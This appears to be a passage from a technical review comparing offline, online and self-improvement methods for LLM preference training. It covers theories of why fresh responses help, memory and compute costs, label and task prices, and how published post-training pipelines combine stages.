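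Most of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Only Xu and colleagues trained a policy much larger than 14 billion, in their programming tests, and PPO improved relative to SFT as model size increased. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO scored 0.6 points below SFT at 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points above it at 13 billion and 5.8 above it at 34 billion. If that trend holds more widely, experiments on small models understate the value of online training, but three sizes of one model on one kind of task are weak evidence.

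The largest margins also come from tests judged by another language model. An online method trains against a reward model, and if the reward model and the judge share a bias, such as toward a certain style, the policy can score higher without becoming more useful. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem. On such tests, online DPO led by only three to five points in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and those figures are probably safer for planning.

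None of these seven studies compares a self-improvement method with both online and offline methods under equal conditions. The SAIL experiments described earlier come closest. In them, the policy's own labels worked about as well as a reward model's, but the experiments used a very small model and unequal training times.

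## Why does training on fresh responses help?

Fresh responses seem to help for two reasons. A separate reward model learns more than a policy does from the same preference pairs, and using it to score new responses applies what it learned to the policy's current mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much each reason contributes, and one group argues that the responses need not be fresh.

### The puzzle

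Online training has an obvious advantage when the new responses are judged by a verifier, a person or a reward model trained on extra data, because every judgement adds information that the offline dataset lacks. The advantage is harder to explain when both methods start from the same preference pairs. The offline method trains the policy directly on those pairs, while the online method uses them to train a reward model, which then scores new responses that no person ever sees. Those scores are based only on the original pairs and the network the reward model started as, and the offline policy had access to both.

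By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Fitting a reward model and sampling from the policy are both forms of processing, so on this argument online training should at best match offline training.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) point out that two familiar arguments for RL don't explain why training on fresh responses helps. The first is that a robot that acts for itself learns to recover from its errors, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. The second is that rewards are simpler to learn than policies, but developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

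### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes give the same result under ideal conditions. The proof treats a policy as a reward model, with its log-probability for a response as the reward:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

It assumes that the separate reward model can express exactly the functions that policies can express in this way, and that training always finds the best solution. The simplest version has no reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for high entropy.

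1. Offline training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities best fit the pairs under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Reward modelling fits the same pairs with the same loss over the same set of functions, so it finds the same function, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.
3. RL maximises reward plus entropy. The solution makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is just $\hat\pi$, the policy that offline training had already found.

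Suppose 80% of labellers prefer summary A to summary B. A reward model fits this by scoring A $\log 4$, or 1.39, higher than B, and RL then makes A four times as likely as B. Offline training fits a policy in which A has 80% of the two summaries' combined probability, which also makes A four times as likely.

A second theorem extends the result to DPO and RLHF with a reference model, provided that the policy can express the best of all possible policies. Neither theorem depends on how large or varied the dataset is. Any gap between the two methods in practice must therefore come from a broken assumption. Either the two models can't express the same functions, or training doesn't reach the optimum, or several solutions fit the pairs equally well and the two methods reach different ones.

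### Changing only the sampling

Tang and colleagues trained models both online and offline with the IPO loss, and looked for the cause by ruling out possible explanations. Adapting a method from Gao and colleagues, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people to relabel four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they used the same pairs to train a second preference model, the same size as the policy, which then labelled the policy's own responses.

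At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, online policies generally had higher win rates than offline policies, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summarisation and helpfulness and small for the other two. The online runs used a single setting, while the offline runs benefited from a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths.

Online training may help because it covers more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of responses and its label from an online run. Training offline on these pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, so they shuffled the pairs to change when the policy saw each one. This did little better than ordinary offline training on three datasets, but came close to the online result on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and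 colleagues' finding that semi-online training works about as well as fully online training.

The quality of the offline responses mattered less than their closeness to the starting policy, the SFT model. Tang and colleagues tested whether poor responses were holding offline training back by using fully trained online policies, which win often, to write both responses in each pair. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. In theory, it should have produced a better policy than the one that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that the data covers every possible response. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model.

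The third test measured how accurately the models picked the better response. The separate preference model was right on roughly 70% to 90% of its training pairs, while an offline policy used as a judge peaked at around 70%. Among the offline policies, however, accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate of the responses they wrote. The online policies ranked less than half of the dataset's pairs correctly but still wrote better responses than the offline policies.

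To test whether IPO was the cause, Tang and colleagues replaced it with SFT on the better response in each pair. Online training kept its lead except on Chatbot Arena. Unlike with IPO, offline training on the shuffled record matched the online run. The timing of the data may therefore matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of the worse response.

Finally, they trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew, but it did not close.

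The puzzle remains partly open because the two models did not meet the theorem's condition. The preference model read both responses together, so it could represent preferences that a policy, which scores each response separately, cannot.

### A simple judge narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues came closer to meeting that condition. They trained Pythia models, which are small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They built the reward model by adding one layer to the same SFT model that the policy started from. Every run used the DPO loss. In what they call online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

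| Win rate against human-written summaries | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT model takes as many training steps as one offline pass, so longer training does not explain its lead of about six points. With 600 test posts, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly two points, which is too large to tell which of the two online versions of the larger model is better.

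The policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before DPO began, so the method is much closer to offline training than its name suggests. A policy can evidently benefit from a reward model without writing new responses at every step. The new pairs also differ from the old ones in their text as well as their labels, because they contain the best and worst of 25 summaries written by the policy itself.

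In a further test, Swamy and colleagues had the smaller SFT model write the original pairs too, with GPT-4o as the labeller. Offline DPO then reached a win rate of 56.8% and online DPO from the SFT model 58.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Another round of training on summaries from the offline DPO model raised the win rate to 65.2%. The test had no second offline pass for comparison, so extra training may account for some of the rise.

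They also tested and rejected simpler explanations. If the extra samples merely made the optimisation easier, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. A difference in regularisation cannot explain the gap either, because the online and offline runs used the same kind of penalty.

Their own explanation relies on judging being easier than producing, the looser sense of the generation-verification gap. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy has to choose each token with the rest of the response in view. For the objective of reward plus entropy, the value it must learn for a partial response is

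$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } y_{\le t}} e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the response. In the email example, a reward model can check whether a finished summary mentions the Friday deadline. The policy has to know, from the first word on, which openings are likely to lead to a summary that does.

Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. Reward modelling therefore tends to produce a fairly simple reward model, and RL then finds the best policy for it. Together, the two stages search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but generalise badly. The narrower search lets online training generalise better from the same information. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training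 would give the same result if it searched only the smaller set, but they see no obvious way to impose that limit without training a reward model first.

Two measurements support the idea that the judge is simpler than the policy. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 25 summaries of a post, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose the best one about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Reward models also fit held-out human choices better than policies trained as judges on the same pairs, even when no reference model constrained the policies.

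This account also implies that online training should lose its advantage where judging an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which leaves almost nothing to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and adding a round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary not given to the models. Judging accurately would require the reference, and a model with the reference could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, compared with 0.352 after a further online round and 0.358 after a second offline pass.

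Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may differ too little for 25 samples to offer a useful contrast. A reward model that can't see the reference probably measures overlap with it poorly, in which case it wouldn't help any method. Swamy and colleagues present the idea as the one they failed to falsify. They expect the gap to widen on tasks that require longer planning, such as the tasks research agents do.

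### When a model cannot express the best answer

The equivalence theorem fails if either model is too limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Here RLHF means training a reward model and then applying RL.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
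|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Depends on the models |

If only the policy has limited capacity, RLHF uses that capacity to earn the highest reward on responses the policy writes, while DPO uses it to match preferences across the pairs in the dataset, many of which may contain responses the policy would rarely write. If only the reward model is limited, the policy learns its errors under RLHF but not under DPO. When both models are limited but can express the same functions, RLHF and DPO again perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Online DPO's advantage here does not help explain the puzzle, because in this theory it receives true preferences for its new responses, which are new information.

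Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to test the cases where only the policy or only the reward model is limited. When they limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, RLHF did better than DPO. When they instead froze most of the reward model, DPO did better.

Their analysis of finite data addresses the puzzle more directly. Suppose a response has $d$ measurable features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a well-chosen reward model shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than about $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. The cause is the value function $Q$, which mixes the reward with the reference model's tendencies, so a reward that depends on a few features becomes a target that depends on nearly all of them.

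This makes the simple-judge explanation precise, but only for a narrow case. The proof covers two-token responses and large datasets, and it requires fitting the reward model with a procedure that limits how many features it can use. A more practical procedure has a weaker guarantee. In the GPT-2 experiments, reward models learned more than DPO from small samples of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs.

Unlike Swamy and colleagues, Shi and colleagues attribute the ROUGE-L result to a policy too limited for online DPO to improve. If the policy is the bottleneck, PPO with a good reward model could still beat DPO on that task, but it should have no advantage if judging a response is as hard as producing one. The original experiment used only DPO, so it can't show which explanation is right.

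### How much the separate judge contributes

If the reward model learns preferences better than the policy does, an offline policy might benefit from it without generating new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method called DP3O. It trains a separate preference model on the dataset, then trains the policy on the same pairs. As in SAIL, each label mixes the recorded choice with a model's probability, but DP3O takes that probability from the separate preference model instead of the policy. A pair whose responses are about equally likely to be preferred therefore changes the policy less than a pair with a clear favorite.

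The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, about 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, with either the separate preference model or the policy's own log-ratios as the judge. Together the results nearly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of fresh responses:

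| Average win rate | Dataset responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate judge | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% |

The separate judge and fresh responses each help with or without the other. The judge adds 4.7 points on old responses and 5.9 on fresh ones. Fresh responses add 3.5 points without the judge and 4.7 with it. The comparison in the lower row is inexact because DP3O used probabilities while iterative DPO used plain winners and losers. When Zhang and colleagues gave iterative DPO probabilities too, it reached 74.3%, raising the gain from fresh responses to 6.3 points. DP3O closed only about half of the gap here, although they describe it as comparable to iterative DPO.

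They also showed why a separate judge might generalise better. They assigned the winners in a preference dataset at random, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained both kinds of judge from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. The DPO policy memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the separate preference model did no better than guessing. Because training lasted three passes over the data, the result shows how readily each model fits noise, not what it could fit in principle, but the simple-judge account only requires that the separate model memorise less readily.

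The benefit of fresh responses depends on the judge being accurate. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preferences, iterative DPO still beat DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, but DP3O beat both with 59.6%. With 45% flipped, DPO reached 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%, while iterative DPO fell from 19.3% after one round to 11.3% after three, as each round trained the policy further on the judge's errors.

### Whether the responses have to be fresh

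*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) argues that the source of the responses is incidental. It extends the prospect theory behind KTO, in which people tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. The paper proposes that people misjudge what a language model is likely to write in the same way, and that training serves them best when it weights responses by these perceived probabilities. On this account, samples from the current policy help because they come closer to that weighting than old data does. The paper also proves that PPO's clipping is a special case of the same distortion.

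If so, old data should work as long as the loss weights it correctly. Every few steps, the humanline version of a loss replaces the reference model with the policy from one step earlier. It also clips each token's probability ratio, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48, before the ratio enters the loss.

One test of this used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The humanline versions, trained on the same offline data, matched the online ones. In mathematics, GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did significantly worse when it sampled responses 64 times less often, but the humanline version did not. It scored 59.3% on MATH500, the same as ordinary online GRPO.

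The same reward model labelled the offline and online responses, so a separate judge alone cannot explain the original gap. But the ordinary online runs refreshed their reference model and the offline runs did not, so the gap could come from older responses, an older reference model, or both. Refreshing the reference model produced most of the humanline gain, although closing the gap completely also required clipping.

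A simpler explanation, which does not depend on human perception, would fit these results. DPO's updates on a pair normally shrink as the margin grows, but refreshing the reference model keeps resetting the margin to near zero. Training therefore keeps changing the model, and clipping stops it from changing too much. Liu and colleagues never measured how likely people think a model's responses are, but assumed the pattern that psychologists had found for bets with money. The success in mathematics, where a program checks the answer, also makes perception look less important, though the researchers suggest it may still matter because the reasoning is in ordinary language.

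Old data also worked better when it resembled the policy's own outputs. Training went significantly worse on the quarter of the dataset that was least likely under the starting model, where the typical token had a probability below about 0.7. Tang and colleagues likewise got better offline results from pairs close to the starting policy.

### Which explanations fit together

The simple-judge hypothesis, the result on rewards with few relevant features and the DP3O experiments are compatible, since in all three a separate model learns more from the pairs than the policy can. But none of them explains why a policy should need new responses once it has that model's labels. In the shuffled runs of Tang and colleagues, the policy trained on responses from an online run, labelled by a separate preference model, and still fell short on three of four datasets.

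Timing probably matters because the loss can penalise a mistake that the policy no longer makes. Early in training, a policy may often write summaries that invent a reason for the supplier's delay, and a pair that penalises this corrects a real fault. If the pair arrives later, the loss lowers the probability of a summary that is already unlikely, and that probability can move to any other response. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in the dataset lost the most probability in offline runs, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

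Humanline conflicts with this, because it made old responses work as well as new ones. Both findings could be right, since Tang and colleagues kept the reference model fixed, which may be when stale data does most of its harm. Repeating their shuffled run with a refreshed reference model and clipped ratios would test this. If the policy then performed as well as the online run, the fixed reference model would have been the main problem. If it still fell short, fresh responses would help in a way that a better judge or loss could not replace.

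Testing the perceptual claim would take a different experiment. Researchers could ask people how likely they think a model is to give various responses, derive a clipping range from their answers, and compare it with a range chosen only to keep training stable.

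## What does each family cost in computation and labels?

Offline training needs the least computation because it doesn't require the policy to generate responses. An online run needs several times as many operations per prompt and spends most of its time generating responses. Self-improvement needs few or no new labels, but judging the responses can take more computation than generating them.

### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

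Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 GB of memory if it is trained and 16 GB if it is frozen.

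SFT, ORPO and SimPO need only the policy, and DPO adds a frozen reference model. PPO uses four models and trains two of them, the policy and the value model. GRPO has no value model. Online methods usually also load a second copy of the policy into software built for fast generation.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory | With generating copy | Same, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
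| SFT, ORPO, SimPO | 1 | 0 | 128 GB | – | 17 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 144 GB | – | 17 GB |
| GRPO, verifier and no KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 128 GB | 144 GB | 33 GB |
| GRPO, reward model and KL penalty | 1 | 2 | 160 GB | 176 GB | 49 GB |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 288 GB | 304 GB | 49 GB |

GRPO with a verifier needs no more memory for its models than DPO does. But DPO's data is fixed, so a team can save 16 GB by computing the reference model's probabilities once, storing them and unloading that model.

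The table leaves out the memory that training uses to hold intermediate results, which grows with the number and length of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO needs less of this memory because a DPO step handles only two responses per prompt, while a GRPO step handles the whole group.

The last column assumes low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, but a rank-16 adapter trains only 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000. If the adapters have 40 million parameters in total, training takes 16 GB for the frozen weights and 0.6 GB for the adapters. Switching the adapters off restores the starting model, so the reference model takes no extra memory. PPO's value model can be a second set of adapters on the same frozen weights,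 which avoids most of the extra memory it would otherwise need.

### Operations per prompt

Running one token through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about $6N$, because computing the gradients adds about $4N$. The examples below use 500-token responses and a reward model the same size as the policy, and exclude prompt tokens.

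A DPO pair contains 1,000 tokens. Training the policy on them takes 6,000N operations and running the reference model takes 2,000N, for a total of 8,000N. GRPO with eight responses processes 4,000 tokens. Generating the responses, scoring them and running the reference model take 8,000N each, and training takes 24,000N, for a total of 48,000N.

| Method | Generation | Reward model | Reference model | Training | Total |
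|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one recorded pair | – | – | 2,000N | 6,000N | 8,000N |
| Online DPO, best and worst of 8 | 8,000N | 8,000N | 2,000N | 6,000N | 24,000N |
| GRPO, 8 responses, verifier only | 8,000N | – | – | 24,000N | 32,000N |
| GRPO, 8 responses, both models | 8,000N | 8,000N | 8,000N | 24,000N | 48,000N |

GRPO with both models therefore needs six times as many operations per prompt as DPO. Online DPO needs half as many as GRPO because it trains on only two of the eight responses. PPO also has to train its value model, so it needs at least 9,000N operations per response, compared with 6,000N for GRPO.

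Adapters save less computation than memory. Every token still passes through the whole model, but training no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces computation from about $6N$ to about $4N$ FLOPs per token.

### Why generation takes most of the time

Generation accounts for a sixth to a quarter of GRPO's operations in these examples, but it takes a much larger share of the time. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 32 H800 GPUs. Generation took 72% of each step's time in mathematics, 66% in programming and 71% on tasks scored by a language model. Training took 21% to 23%.

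Generating responses is slow partly because a model has to write its tokens in order. For each new token, the GPU must read all the parameters from memory, which is 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, needs about 5 milliseconds to read them and less than 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. During training, the whole response already exists, so the GPU can process all the tokens in a 500-token response each time it reads the parameters. Generating many responses at once also lets them share each read, but the GPU still has to read a separate record of the earlier tokens in every response.

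The other reason is that some responses are much longer than the rest. In the same experiments, three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit of 16,000. GPUs that had finished their short responses sat idle until the last long response was done.

A slow judge adds to the time. In *SetGRPO* (2026), an 82-second GRPO step spent 48 seconds on generation and 18 on grading.

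### Measured training times

The runs below used different data and hardware, so only those from the same source are comparable. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gives times for SFT and GRPO. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) gives them for DPO and SimPO, and *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) for two online methods. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports much larger GRPO runs.

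| Source | Method and model | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Mid-Training* | SFT, 4B | 4 Pro 6000 | 1.5 | 6 |
| | GRPO for 5,000 steps, 4B | 4 Pro 6000 | 17–19 | 68–76 |
| *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* | SimPO, 8B | 4 A100 | 3.2 | 13 |
| | DPO, 8B | 4 A100 | 4.3 | 17 |
| Yang and colleagues | Online DPO, 7B or 8B | 8 H100 | 6.6 | 53 |
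| | PPO, 7B or 8B | 8 H100 | 15.6 | 125 |
| *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* | GRPO, 0.8B | 64 H100 | 61 | 3,904 |
| | GRPO, 9B | 64 H100 | 90 | 5,760 |

In the last two rows, operation counts are a poor predictor of training time. The larger model has 11 times as many parameters but took only 1.5 times as long to train. Training time depended more on the number of responses, and nearly doubled when that number doubled.

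A separate reward model also needs preparation. *Range-GRPO* (2026) compares its method with UARM, which took 19.0 hours in total, including 2.6 hours to prepare the reward model. UARM used four GPUs for the policy and a fifth for the reward model. Range-GRPO alternated between running the policy and the judge on four GPUs, and training took 16.3 hours.

Commercial prices reflect the difference between offline and online training. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* explains that customers pay for supervised and preference tuning by the number of tokens in the dataset, which they know in advance. They pay for reinforcement tuning by the hour, and the rate for the reasoning model o4-mini is \$100.

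### Keeping the GPUs busy

Asynchronous training reduces idle time, and DeepSeek uses it for nearly all its RL and on-policy distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Once enough responses are ready, the system pauses generation, trains the policy and resumes the unfinished responses with the new parameters. It reuses the stored record of their earlier tokens instead of processing those tokens again.

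As a side effect, short responses dominate the early batches because they finish first, so the system can discard some of them. Long responses may also contain tokens from several versions of the policy, so training ignores tokens that are too old.

Other systems save time while still training only on responses from the current policy. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) updates the copy of the model that generates responses at the start of each iteration, then runs generation and training in parallel. All the responses in an iteration come from the same policy, so the RL algorithm doesn't need to correct for old data.

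RollPacker, built by Gao and Zhao's team, instead starts 25% more prompts and responses than it will use and keeps those that finish first. It runs the slow prompts later, in occasional separate rounds. On up to 128 GPUs, training ran 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as with a standard system. Keeping the first eight of ten responses to a prompt favours short ones, but accuracy followed nearly the same curve as in ordinary training.

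### Learning from older responses

A team can save more by generating fewer responses and using them for longer. Like Humanline, OAPL changes the loss so that older responses remain useful. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, derive it from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with the copy that generated the responses as the reference model. The loss for each response is

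$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the generating copy and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and $\beta = 1$. Then $\hat V$ is 0.36, and the target log-ratios are 0.64 for a correct answer and −0.36 for a wrong one. The loss reaches zero when correct answers are 1.9 times as likely as under the generating copy and wrong ones 0.7 times as likely. The loss therefore pulls the policy back if it overshoots, which limits the harm from training on old responses for a long time.

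Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, refreshing the copy that generates responses every 50 updates. It did better on three sets of competition problems than a model trained with GRPO on responses at most one update old. Training also remained stable with 100 updates between refreshes.

For programming, a 14-billion-parameter model generated responses in only two rounds. It first answered every training problem eight times and trained on the results for about 400 updates (the abstract says more than 400). It then answered 4,000 of the problems again and trained on those responses four times. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which others had trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO.

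OAPL used about 200,000 responses, roughly a third as many as DeepCoder, which used about 650,000, or 580,000 if the shorter responses from its early training count as half. OAPL saved less in training because it reused its second batch. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four saved models and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence that OAPL produces a better model.

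### Choosing which prompts need new responses

Generation also takes less computation if the online phase is short, as in Verma and Ravindran's experiment, or if it skips prompts the policy already handles well. Yang and colleagues' method, MetaAPO, skips such prompts. It starts with a preference dataset and measures how strongly the policy favors the chosen response in each pair. A small network turns this score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1-w$, the policy generates eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst.

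The policy then trains on both pairs, with weight $w$ on the recorded one and $1-w$ on the new one. Every eight steps, the small network learns from recent results to lower $w$ where the policy agrees more strongly with the new pairs than with the recorded ones.

MetaAPO generated 58% as many responses as ordinary online training. With MetaAPO, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 43.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.0% for online DPO and 40.5% for PPO. The win rate fell to 42.0% when MetaAPO generated new responses for every prompt, and to 38.5% when it did so for a random half of them, so the choice of prompts matters as well as their number.

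The whole run took 186 minutes on eight H100s, less than half of online DPO's 395. Most of the saving came from generating and scoring responses, which took 106 minutes instead of 337. Generating 42% fewer responses does not fully explain that drop. The listed times for sampling and training add up to only 165 minutes, which leaves 21 minutes of the run unaccounted for.

DOTA (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*) needs fewer generated responses and no recorded preferences. It groups similar prompts and generates responses to a few from each group. It then samples more prompts from groups where the policy tends to give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, while still occasionally sampling from the others. This cut the computation for online DPO to about a third, with comparable accuracy on three models of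 up to 8 billion parameters.

### The price of preference labels

Human labels can cost more than training. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs from about \$1 to more than \$10, while one from a leading AI model costs less than \$0.01. At those prices, labeling 60,000 pairs would cost from about \$60,000 to more than \$600,000 with humans and less than \$600 with AI.

The cost gap between human and AI labels was smaller a few years ago. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost \$0.67 and an AI label \$0.06. *HRLAIF* (2024) reported ¥6.3 for a pair judged by three people and ¥0.32 for AI labels on nine responses to a prompt. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so the AI labels cost about ¥0.01 per pair.

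Human labelling also takes time. Lambert describes a small contract that costs about \$500,000 and runs for six weeks, and says buyers should expect to discard much of the early data. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent about \$8 million on preference labels for Llama 2. Labels also lose value as the model changes.

Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. More data averages out noise but not bias. Better instructions can make AI labels more accurate. In *HRLAIF*, a multi-stage procedure raised the accuracy of AI labels for mathematics problems from 55.6% to 80.0%, for an extra ¥0.03 per prompt.

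Online methods need far more judgements than offline methods. DeepSeek's first GRPO run required 9.2 million scores, which would have cost \$9.2 million if people had provided them at \$1 each. A reward model needs labels only for its training data, and each further score takes one pass through the model.

### The price of verifiable tasks

Mathematics problems with known answers are cheap because large public collections exist. Tasks for agents, such as fixing a program or updating a customer database, need a working environment and a reliable test of success. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI and found that a task typically costs \$200 to \$2,000, and in rare cases \$20,000.

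A task costs more than a preference label, but its verifier can score any number of responses. If the verifier for a \$1,000 task scores 64 responses in each of five training runs, each score costs about \$3, and further runs lower the cost per score. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking a task's most important quality, and achieving it takes many rounds of testing.

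The computation used to train on a task may cost as much as the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at \$15 per million. One run then costs \$480 per task, and five runs cost \$2,400. They conclude that developers should spend similar amounts on the tasks themselves. Their company sells such tasks, and they used the customer price for tokens, which may be well above the developer's own cost.

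AI-written tasks are much cheaper than expert-written ones. *AutoGym* (2026) estimates \$2 to \$8 per task, compared with \$500 to \$1,000 for an expert's. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), an RL task with a tested verifier cost \$4.36 and took 16 minutes to produce. An SFT task cost \$0.86, because a language model could judge the recorded attempts once, without a verifier that had to stay reliable through repeated training.

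### What self-improvement uses instead of labels

Self-improvement methods vary widely in how much they reduce the need for labels. Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. At Lambert's prices, its 182,831 AI comparisons would cost less than \$2,000 today, while the same number of human labels would cost at least \$180,000.

| Method | Main outside data | Judging calls per prompt |
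|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 3,200 written examples and 1,630 grading examples | 12 |
| Meta-rewarding | The same grading examples and 20,000 prompts | 77, plus comparisons of judgements |
| SIGMA with SFT | A specification and a list of domains | At least 16 |
| DICE | A preference dataset | None |
| SPIN | 50,000 demonstrations | None |
| TTRL | Questions | None |

Self-rewarding makes 12 grading calls per prompt because the model grades each of four responses three times. The 3,964 pairs from its first round therefore took at least 47,000 calls. Meta-rewarding grades each of seven responses 11 times, which takes 385,000 calls for the 5,000 prompts in a round. Comparing every pair of the 11 judgements of one response in both orders would add 110 calls per prompt.

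These grading calls can take more computation than writing the responses. A call that reads 700 tokens, including the response and the grading instructions, and writes a 100-token judgement takes 1,600N operations. At that rate, self-rewarding would use about 19,000N per prompt for judging but only 4,000N for writing four 500-token responses. DPO training would bring the total to about 31,000N, nearly four times as much as DPO on a recorded pair. The 77 grading calls in meta-rewarding would take about 123,000N.

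Methods without judging calls do not always need less computation. TTRL generates 64 responses per question and trains on half of them. At 500 tokens per response, this takes 160,000N FLOPs per question, 20 times as many as a DPO pair.

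## Which methods do published training pipelines combine?

Most published pipelines start offline, with SFT on responses collected in advance, and finish online. In 2024, the stage in between was usually DPO, but the pipelines for several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 (models whose parameters anyone can download) instead train specialists with RL and merge them by on-policy distillation. Self-improvement is rarely a separate stage, though DeepSeek-V4's pipeline uses the policy to judge its own responses during RL.

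### From three stages to many specialists

Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* is a 2026 conversation between Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The table follows their account of how recipes changed.

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
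| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute, 2024) | SFT, DPO, RL with verifiers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | SFT, RL, SFT on filtered responses, RL |
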